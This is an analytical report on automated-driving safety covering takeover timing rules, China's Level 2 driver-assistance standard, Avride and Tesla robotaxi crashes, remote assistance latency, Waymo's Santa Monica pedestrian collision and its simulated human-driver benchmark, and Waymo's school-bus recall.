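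The car must go on driving safely throughout the 10 seconds, even if the hazard is closer than that. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, which is further than it can reliably detect an unexpected obstacle. If it detects a closed lane 200 metres ahead, it will get there in about 5.5 seconds at that speed. To stop in time, it has to brake by itself at about 3.3 m/s² while the takeover request is still running.

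This means the manufacturer can no longer rely on a driver who takes over in one second, and must build a car that either detects problems early or handles them without the driver. The regulation lists roadworks among the "unplanned events" that are unknown in advance but very likely to happen, so a manufacturer cannot treat a construction site as a rare exception. It also limits the system's speed to what its sensors and the conditions allow. A car that could recognise a barrier only from 64 metres away would have to drive below about 91 km/h to stop in time when braking at 5 m/s², even if it began braking immediately.

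The takeover request, the minimum risk manoeuvre and the emergency manoeuvre all depend on the car detecting the hazard. An undetected barrier triggers none of them, and a driver who is legitimately watching a film has no reason to look up. Driving more slowly doesn't help either if the sensors pick up the object but the software fails to recognise it as an obstacle. The regulation forbids the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which makes such a crash the car's failure and not the driver's. This rule doesn't give anyone in the car more time to react, but it does give manufacturers a strong reason to find failures to recognise hazards before they sell the car.

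At Level 2, a separate United Nations regulation for driver assistance leaves responsibility with the driver, so a system can warn late or not at all and still be working as designed.

### What China changed

In April 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test driver assistance rigorously and avoid exaggerated marketing, according to the timeline in Caixin's *Xiaomi Recalls 117000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025). In August the ministry and the market regulator proposed closer supervision of recalls and stricter checks on production.

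The ministry started work on a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in 2024, before the crash, and published a draft in September 2025. The draft states that these systems are not autonomous driving. China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* explains that this was meant to curb slogans such as "zero takeover", which could make drivers less vigilant. More honest advertising will probably help only a little, given that drivers in the Gothenburg experiments crashed even after researchers told them about the car's limitations.

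Wu reported that the draft also included a motorway roadworks test similar to the scene of the SU7 crash. This may be the most useful change for preventing a repeat, because it tests the car's own ability to see a barrier and respond. As with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, testing one known scene is not enough, so the test would need to vary the layout, lighting and type of barrier.

A later draft, from April 2026, described the driver-monitoring rules in more detail. According to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, the car must continuously check whether the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road, and escalate its alerts from a prompt to an immediate takeover warning. If a driver exceeds a set number of hands-off or eyes-off episodes, the system must not switch on again for a time. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for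 Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists Xiaomi and Tesla among the many companies that helped write the draft.

Zhu had called for such a lockout days after the crash, arguing that a driver who stays distracted after more than one alert should lose access to NOA. A lockout could have stopped the SU7 driver only if it took effect after very few alerts, since the published log shows just one distraction alert and one prompt to hold the wheel in 17 minutes. The time limits Gasgoo describes cover how long a driver may look away or let go of the wheel. They do not set how many seconds of warning the car must give before it reaches an obstacle, which was the problem in Tongling.

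The government issued the final standard, GB 47955-2026, in the summer of 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems from basic lane keeping to navigation systems like NOA, and includes requirements for data recording, user instructions and user training, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). About 70% of new passenger cars in China now have combined driver assistance, and more than 30% have a navigation system like NOA.

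Two other mandatory standards will follow. A standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode. SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* reports that automatic emergency braking becomes compulsory for light vehicles on 1 January 2028. Such braking would help in a crash like this one only if it responds to barriers as well as to cars and pedestrians.

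Enforcement has also become stricter. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes a one-year campaign that four agencies began in August 2026 to check whether carmakers have tested their driver assistance adequately, whether advertising matches what the cars can do, and whether companies keep complete logs. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets courts order manufacturers to hand over true and complete records when the courts need them to establish the cause of a crash. Families like those of the Tongling victims would then have a way to get more than a company's summary.

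Under the April draft, newly approved models have 13 months from the Level 2 standard's effective date to comply, and existing models have 25. If the final text kept those periods, manufacturers could sell non-compliant existing models until early 2029, nearly four years after the crash.

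## Safety drivers and remote staff in robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi companies pay trained employees to supervise the car, a job Tesla and Xiaomi leave to the owner. The record of Avride, a robotaxi company in Texas, suggests that training helps little when the car gives almost no sign of what it is about to do. Avride is a Nebius subsidiary and has been Uber's partner since 2024, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). It began offering rides to the public in Dallas on 3 December 2025. Five months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. An employee was in the driver's seat in every crash. Avride had only about 200 cars.

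### Lane changes with little warning

*ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, describes the crashes, all of which NHTSA staff watched on video. The cars changed lanes into or in front of other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles that were stopped, moving slowly or entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. In one Dallas crash, according to Avride's account reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car tried to get around a parked pickup at 20 mph and collided with a van in the next lane. In another crash in the same report, a car changing lanes at 7 mph hit a heavy truck.

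None of these documents gives the warning time in seconds, but Avride acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its cars could move sideways so abruptly that the employee had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Avride recalled the software in 223 cars in August 2026.

A rough calculation supports this. Two cars 1.8 m wide, side by side in the middle of 3.6 m lanes, have 1.8 m between them. If one moves sideways at 1 m/s, they touch after 1.8 seconds. Stopping that movement at 3 m/s² reduces this by about 0.2 seconds, so the employee has about 1.6 seconds to start correcting, or about 1.2 seconds beside a truck 2.6 m wide. Test drivers in California took 1.14 seconds on average to take over, so an alert employee might just manage it, but only by recognising the mistake at once, which is difficult because the car normally changes lanes by itself. The employee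 would have to check for a gap at every lane change, and Avride admits that the movement could come without warning whether or not the indicator was on.

In the crashes with stationary objects, low speed helps a supervisor less than one might expect. At 20 mph, a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² can start braking as late as 13 metres from the object. An employee who waits until then to see whether the car will brake has about 0.9 seconds left to start braking hard, compared with 2.8 seconds at 65 mph, though a crash at 20 mph will be much milder.

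Three Avride software updates between January and March 2026 restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the car detected a possible conflict. Every car had them by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation, so the recall mostly documented an earlier fix. To identify the defect, Avride reviewed the crashes together with its records of near misses and employee takeovers, which is better than studying crashes alone.

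A further update in July warns the employee of a likely collision during a sideways movement. There is so little time to react that the warning will mainly help someone whose hands are already on the wheel.

The failure may have returned. In a report Avride filed in July 2026, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, a car turned left from a lane that was not for turning and lightly touched an SUV, apparently in the next lane. The car was running version RC-04-17. If Avride's version numbers are release dates, as they appear to be, this software was newer than the last of the three repairs. One harmless contact is weak evidence, but the car's error closely resembles the defect that Avride says it resolved.

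Avride's cars did not cause every crash since the repair. In June 2026 an SUV pulled out of a parking lot into the side of one travelling at 21 mph. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report, the safety driver tried to avoid the collision but couldn't. The driver was evidently watching the road, unlike Uber's safety driver in Tempe.

The recall covers only the sideways movements, while NHTSA is also investigating the failures to slow and the collisions with stationary objects. The investigation appears to be still open, since the August recall is the last step listed in The Machine Record's online case file, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The file also includes Avride's reply that incidents have become steadily rarer relative to its mileage, but neither NHTSA's opening document nor the recall report contains the mileage needed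 to check this.

### Counting the interventions that succeed

California has tried to count the interventions that crash records leave out. Since 2014, it has required companies testing automated cars in the state to report their "disengagements" every year, meaning the times a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. Companies with test permits drove more than 9 million miles in the twelve months to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

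The reports exclude testing in other states and on private roads, any system below Level 3, and all driving under a deployment permit, which allows regular service rather than testing. They therefore omit takeovers by Avride in Texas and by Tesla owners. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), citing a Reuters investigation.

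Even a single company's figures are hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, points out that miles per disengagement at Nuro, a developer of automated cars, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the figure could also have fallen with the same software if the company tested on harder streets or told its safety drivers to take over sooner.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, and the DMV states that it does not intend the reports for that purpose. For 2019, Waymo reported 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies questioned the value of the data. A company can also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes the tests more dangerous.

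The main weakness of takeover counts is that they don't show what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Nuro's safety drivers took over 244 times in 157,561 miles in 2025, but the annual totals alone don't show whether they prevented many crashes or whether nearly all of those takeovers were precautions. Nuro could find out by simulating each event as if the driver had not touched the controls.

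California finalised new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV had proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that depend less on a safety driver's judgment, including system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking. Under the proposal, hard braking meant slowing by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

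This is a fairer basis for comparison, because 5 m/s² is the same in every car. But it would miss a safety driver who steers away from a conflict or brakes early and gently, as good supervisors usually do. It would also leave out slower streets, where a crash like Avride's at 7 mph could easily happen.

### What companies told Congress about remote staff

A driverless car has no employee at the wheel, but it can send a request for help to remote staff. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Six said their staff give advice and do not drive.

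The car typically starts the exchange with a request, often after stopping at something ambiguous such as an unusual road closure. It then checks the worker's answer against its sensor data and decides whether to follow it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that if nobody answers, Aurora's driverless trucks should reach safety without help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

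Waymo was the most open about its staffing numbers. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, though some cars will have been parked or charging. About half the assistants were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

These figures also show that remote assistants cannot be watching every trip. With 70 people on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week. That is an average of less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

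All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argued in its letter that the number of requests is not a useful measure, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the number of requests, but it doesn't apply to the number of answers that changed what a car did.

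Motional's letter contains a rare sign that companies learn from these sessions. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. Motional has since improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects, and the share is now about 6%. The drop probably reflects real progress, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, and Motional did not publish totals.

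The companies also manage fatigue differently. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than 8 hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. May Mobility also turns its workers' mistakes into training simulations, a form of post-incident analysis applied to people as well as software.

### What a quarter of a second costs

Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker. The table combines the companies' letters with later answers to his office. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

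| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can staff drive the car? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | – | No |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | – | – | No |
| Tesla | – | – | Yes, at up to 10 mph |

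At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car with a 250-millisecond video delay travels about 4.5 metres before the worker sees what its cameras saw. If a remote driver then sends a command and the delay is the same, the car travels another 4.5 metres before receiving it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph and brakes at 7 m/s², and its driver reacts in one second. A driver in the car could stop it in about 41 metres. A remote driver, delayed by about another half-second, would need about 50 metres and would hit an obstacle 41 metres away at about 25 mph. At 10 mph, the same delay adds only 2.2 metres to a stopping distance of about 6 metres, so a low speed limit removes most of the danger, but not all of it.

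Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no comparable threshold for remote assistance, and worries that each company has set its own. For assistance, though, network delay matters much less than the time the worker takes to think. Waymo says the time from request to answer averages "a matter of seconds", so cutting 100 milliseconds would barely shorten it.

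### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars on public roads. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. A remote worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph.

By late November 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote worker was driving:

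| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

The details of the first two crashes come from Tesla's reports to NHTSA, which Alvarez (2026) reproduces in full in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the Houston crash, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes the two in August.

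In both of the earlier Austin crashes, a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for the remote worker's help. Neither report describes the monitor trying to stop the car. At 9 mph, a car can stop in little more than a metre under hard braking, so a person who could reach a brake and reacted within a second could have stopped in time if they recognised the danger about 5 metres away. The monitor may have assumed that the remote driver could see the obstacle, and a second supervisor does not help much if each expects the other to be watching.

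Network delay can't explain all five crashes, because a car travelling at 0.4 mph moves less than 5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. Remote drivers probably also misjudge how much room they have, because they see the scene only through cameras and cannot feel the car touch something. The stump in the Houston crash was hidden, so a driver in the car might have hit it too.

Tesla was slow to disclose these crashes. Markey had asked every company to describe any crash in which remote staff played a part. Tesla didn't answer that question in its letter of March 2026, although both of the earlier Austin crashes had already happened. The public learned how they happened only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports. The letter describes weekly audits of remote sessions and extra coaching for workers who make mistakes, but doesn't mention any change made in response to a particular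 crash. Remote drivers have since hit stationary objects three more times, though at much lower speeds.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is because the reports include only crashes. Tesla does not publish how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in total and finds no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. That absence mainly reflects a design choice, because Waymo and Zoox do not use remote driving in service. They often send someone to fetch the car instead, which takes longer and leaves the car where it is in the meantime.

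### What remote staff can and cannot do

The companies responded to Markey's concerns by saying that remote assistants are not there to prevent collisions. Waymo wrote in its letter that the car itself handles braking and evasive action, and Zoox made the same point about its staff. Waymo also had the auditing firm TÜV SÜD check that its remote work met the industry's definition of assistance and did not amount to driving.

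The companies are right that remote assistants cannot replace a safety driver in an emergency. If an answer takes 5 seconds, a car at 40 mph travels about 90 metres before receiving it. More fundamentally, a car doesn't ask for help with a hazard it has missed, and at Waymo nobody is watching the trip to notice the mistake. Once a company removes the safety driver, only the car can prevent a crash that is seconds away.

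Remote staff are useful when a car has stopped because it cannot interpret a scene that a person can understand at a glance, provided they answer correctly. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice, yet a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Cars probably reject bad advice most reliably when the suggested path contains an obstacle, which their sensors can detect. They are likely to do so less reliably when they requested help because they could not interpret the scene.

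California's new rules set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Better training should reduce wrong answers from remote staff, but it cannot help when the car never sends a request.

Stopping to wait for help can also be dangerous, because a car stopped in a traffic lane on a fast road is a hazard to everyone behind it. Waymo built its 2 mph recovery tool for this situation, so that a specially trained worker could move a stopped car onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

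## A child struck in Santa Monica, 2026: the car compared with a modelled human driver

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera.

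The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the tall SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not given a contact speed. The crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut lists 6 mph, but Waymo also wrote that report.

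### No time for a supervisor

The girl came from the car's left and had almost crossed in front of it when it hit her. The distance from the edge of the SUV to the car's right headlight is perhaps 4 metres, which a child running at 3 m/s covers in about 1.3 seconds.

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds of hard braking, so the car must have reacted within roughly the first 0.6 seconds. California's test drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to react. A safety driver that fast would have reached the brake when the car was already braking hard, too late to make a difference.

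A remote worker would have been slower still, and there was nothing to trigger a request for help before the girl appeared. A Waymo remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the curb.

A supervisor in the car could have helped only by slowing it down before the girl came into view. The dispute about Waymo's 14 mph figure concerns that same period.

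### How to simulate a driver who was not there

Waymo's figure comes from a counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with one thing changed, in this case the driver. The replacement appears to have been NIEON, Waymo's model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo used it on reconstructed fatal crashes. The simulation has six steps:

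1. **Reconstruct the scene.** The model needs everyone's position and speed, and anything that blocked the view. For the fatal crashes, an outside engineering firm worked these out from police reports, photographs and the vehicles' data recorders. In Santa Monica, Waymo had its own car's recordings.
2. **Hand over the car.** The modelled human takes over at the automated car's own position and speed.
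3. **Start the clock.** *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a Waymo paper, points out that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to time a response. Waymo uses the first surprising evidence of a conflict, T₁. Analysts mark this by hand, along with a later point, T₂, at which the stimulus ends.
4. **Add a response time.** Waymo fitted a straight line to data on attentive drivers, so that response time = a + b(T₂ − T₁). The more suddenly a danger develops, the faster the modelled human responds.
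5. **Add an evasive manoeuvre.** Braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulation also tries braking while swerving to either side, unless the swerve would leave the road or hit a fixed object.
6. **Compute the outcome.** If the paths still meet, the simulation gives an impact speed, which an injury model can turn into a probability of serious harm.

Waymo has not published the Santa Monica simulation. It calls the model "peer-reviewed", but a review of the method doesn't cover the inputs to a particular run.

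### A quarter of a second

The published speeds are enough for a rough reconstruction. Suppose the real car and the modelled human both brake as in step 5. From 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the brakes need 0.28 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car travels 2.0 metres and slows to 6.45 m/s. After a further s metres of full braking, its speed is

v = √(6.45² − 2 × 8.3 × s)

For 14 mph (6.26 m/s), s is 0.15 m, so the modelled human started braking about 2.1 metres before contact. For 6 mph (2.68 m/s), s is 2.1 m, so the real car started braking about 4.1 metres before contact. At 17 mph, a car covers the 1.9-metre difference in a quarter of a second.

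That quarter of a second made a large difference to the impact. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph has (14/6)² ≈ 5.4 times the energy of one at 6 mph. The car had lost almost 90% of its kinetic energy before it hit her, while the modelled human would have lost about a third. Injury risk doesn't rise in exact proportion to energy, but the difference is large enough that the car's quick reaction probably spared the girl a worse injury.

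The result is also very sensitive to the human response time. Reacting 0.2 seconds sooner would have reduced the modelled human's impact speed from 14 mph to about 8 mph, and reacting 0.2 seconds later would have increased it to almost 17 mph.

Waymo chooses this response time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing it makes the benchmark stricter or more lenient, much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The benchmark is strict in one respect, because the modelled human is never distracted. Scanlon and colleagues say such a driver "does not exist in the human population". A real driver looking for a parking space or their own child might well have hit the girl at the full 17 mph.

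### What a slower approach would have changed

The modelled human is perfectly attentive but has no chance to be cautious, because the simulation puts it in a car already doing 17 mph beside a line of vehicles at school drop-off time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated cars, considers this the main flaw in Waymo's argument. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the right comparison is a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. Such a driver should be ready for a child to step out between cars at drop-off time, because that is a normal event. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that this driver would have slowed down earlier or taken another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

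The table below extends the rough reconstruction to other speeds to estimate how much a slower approach would have helped. It assumes that the girl comes into view at the same distance from the car each time, and that the modelled human takes 0.8 seconds to respond. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021), a study of collisions in which something blocks the drivers' view, gives 0.8 seconds as the fast end of the usual range, and this fits the estimate that she was visible for about 1.3 seconds. With that response time, the distance is 8.2 metres.

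| Approach speed | Impact speed, Waymo | Impact speed, modelled human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 24 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 8 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | Stops just in time |

These figures are approximate because they come from rounded speeds and an assumed braking profile, but they support Koopman's main point. A driver with human reactions who had slowed to 14 mph would have done better than the Waymo at 17 mph. The Waymo could probably have stopped before reaching the child if it had been going only about 1 mph slower. Going slower would also have given her more time to run clear.

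The top row is more favourable to Waymo. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, and a driver at that speed would have hit her before touching the brake. The modelled human starts at 17 mph only because the Waymo was driving at 17 mph, so the modelled human benefits from any caution the car had shown. The car's low speed may not have been entirely due to caution, because it had recently turned a corner and may still have been speeding up.

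Nobody seems to have published an answer to whether a typical driver would have slowed further. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, whose writer generally favours self-driving cars and visited the area, concludes that drivers there should creep past at drop-off time. But the visit was on a Saturday, and what drivers should do is weak evidence of what they actually do. Measuring how fast other drivers passed the queue on school mornings would be a better test, and the school's surveillance camera may have recorded some of them.

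### Waymo's own evidence on caution

Like Koopman, Waymo's researchers distinguish early caution, which they call "conflict avoidance", from the emergency response, which they call "collision avoidance". They list managing blocked views under conflict avoidance. Scanlon and colleagues state that NIEON measures only collision avoidance. Giving both drivers the same starting speed is a sensible way to isolate their reactions. But in its statement about Santa Monica, Waymo omits that the comparison excludes conflict avoidance, and presents the lower impact speed as evidence of the car's "material safety benefit".

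The fatal-crash study shows how much the missing part can matter. It started from all 107 fatal crashes over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, of which 72 were suitable for simulation. In 36 cases, the simulated Waymo had to respond to somebody else's mistake and had some chance of avoiding a collision:

| Outcome of the 36 cases | Waymo | Modelled human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoided by early caution alone | 20 | 20 (inherited from Waymo) |
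| Avoided by emergency action | 12 | 10 |
| Collision | 4 | 6 |

Early caution prevented 20 collisions, while the Waymo's faster reactions prevented only two more than the modelled human's. Two cases out of 36 are too few to show that one avoids more crashes than the other, although the Waymo had a lower injury risk in all six cases where the modelled human crashed. The 20 shouldn't all count as evidence of exceptional caution, because some of the original drivers were impaired and obeying the speed limit may have been enough to avoid a collision.

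One case shows how giving the modelled human the Waymo's speed can distort the comparison. The real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. The Waymo's speed was exactly the limit, so the modelled human had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver.

### Where the replay starts and who runs it

A replay that starts when the girl appears can show whether the car reacted well, but not whether it should have been going more slowly. To judge that, the replay has to start several seconds earlier and let the modelled driver choose a speed. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, includes perceiving risk in time among the requirements for a "careful" reference driver.

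Starting the replay earlier creates a different problem, because a change in speed also changes when the car arrives. *OnCue* (2026) tested driving software in simulated scenes where a hidden road user emerges with one, two or three seconds to respond. In 29 situations with a cyclist, one program avoided a collision with one second to respond but crashed with three. In the one-second test it typically arrived about a second ahead of the reference car, so it probably avoided some collisions by passing before the cyclist got there. A simulated driver who speeds past the school might likewise miss the girl by luck. Repeating the replay with small changes in her timing would help show whether this had happened, as would recording how hard each driver braked.

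Waymo ran its own replay, as Uber did after its crash in Tempe, and it also built the modelled human and held the recordings. That doesn't make the 14 mph figure wrong, and outsiders can criticise Waymo's method because it is published. But they cannot check the two most important inputs, which are when the modelled driver's response time began and how long it lasted. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

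Waymo does not appear to have answered Koopman directly. The nearest thing to a reply is ReD (Reference Driver), a new model that Waymo (2026) developed with Delft University of Technology and introduced in June. ReD continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do and chooses its own manoeuvre. Waymo says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, an ability NIEON lacks. Outside researchers can examine the research code, which Waymo has released for non-commercial use. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) confirms that the January figure came from the older model.

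The evidence for ReD so far comes from other situations. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a preprint, tested it on vehicles that drift into the driver's lane or pull out at intersections. For the intersections, the researchers compared its response times with those of 52 people in a driving simulator, counting only each person's first conflict because people came to expect the later ones. A close match there would not be enough for Santa Monica, where a 0.2-second error in response time could change the modelled driver's impact speed from 14 mph to 8 or 17. Waymo does not seem to have published a replay of the crash using ReD. A replay that began as the car turned onto 24th Street would directly answer the critics, provided the model had first been shown to match how people drive past schools.

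### What the investigators have found so far

Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes.

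The NTSB's preliminary report says the car hit the girl about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, but it leaves open whether the car had been speeding. College Towns, writing before that location was public, stated that it had. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the car could also have left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at only about 0.8 m/s², to reach 17 mph before it braked. The NTSB has not published the car's speed log, which would show whether it was speeding.

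NHTSA has asked for much of the evidence needed for a fuller analysis, including 30 seconds of video before the impact, any simulations, and every relevant change to the software. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo has tested a slower approach or changed how its cars pass a school queue. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation again in November without reporting a result, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

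## Waymo and stopped school buses: a fix followed by more violations

The Santa Monica crash happened once, so the lack of a second one is weak evidence that Waymo has prevented a repeat. It is easier to judge whether Waymo has stopped its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, because they did this often enough to count violations before and after a repair. In Texas, a driver must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (a stop sign that swings out from the side), and may not go on until the bus moves again. The Austin school district counted 24 violations by Waymo's driverless cars between August 2025 and mid-January 2026.

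### An update introduced the fault

Waymo gave its account of the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers the software in 3,067 cars:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August | Waymo releases new driverless software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
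| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The fault arose when Waymo's August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses, and it had worked acceptably with the old predictions. With the new ones, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the road.

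Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who criticised Waymo's Santa Monica comparison, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a car waiting for a bus to load children has no reason to clear the road, because the bus will not leave until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals. The fix applies much the same logic, so Waymo's cars now prioritise staying stopped for a bus with active signals over clearing the way.

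Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring, about a week after the new software became widespread, but only later recognised what it was. It took 38 days from that event to find the cause and decide what to do, and another 18 to get the fix to every car. A staged rollout is sensible when an update caused the problem, since a rushed repair could introduce another fault. But the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered roughly 16 million miles in those 56 days.

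On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Eight days later, Waymo decided to file one. Every car already had the update by then, so the recall didn't change how the cars drove. But it put the defect and the remedy on record, which allowed NHTSA to open a recall query when violations continued.

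### Austin's count

Cameras on Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) buses film vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. They recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

On 5 November, Waymo assured the district by letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the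 law.

Those five cases are weak evidence that the fix failed. The last was on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so any of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo could settle this from its records of which version each car was running, but it has not published them. The cases are better evidence that the letter was premature, because on 5 November the rollout had just begun.

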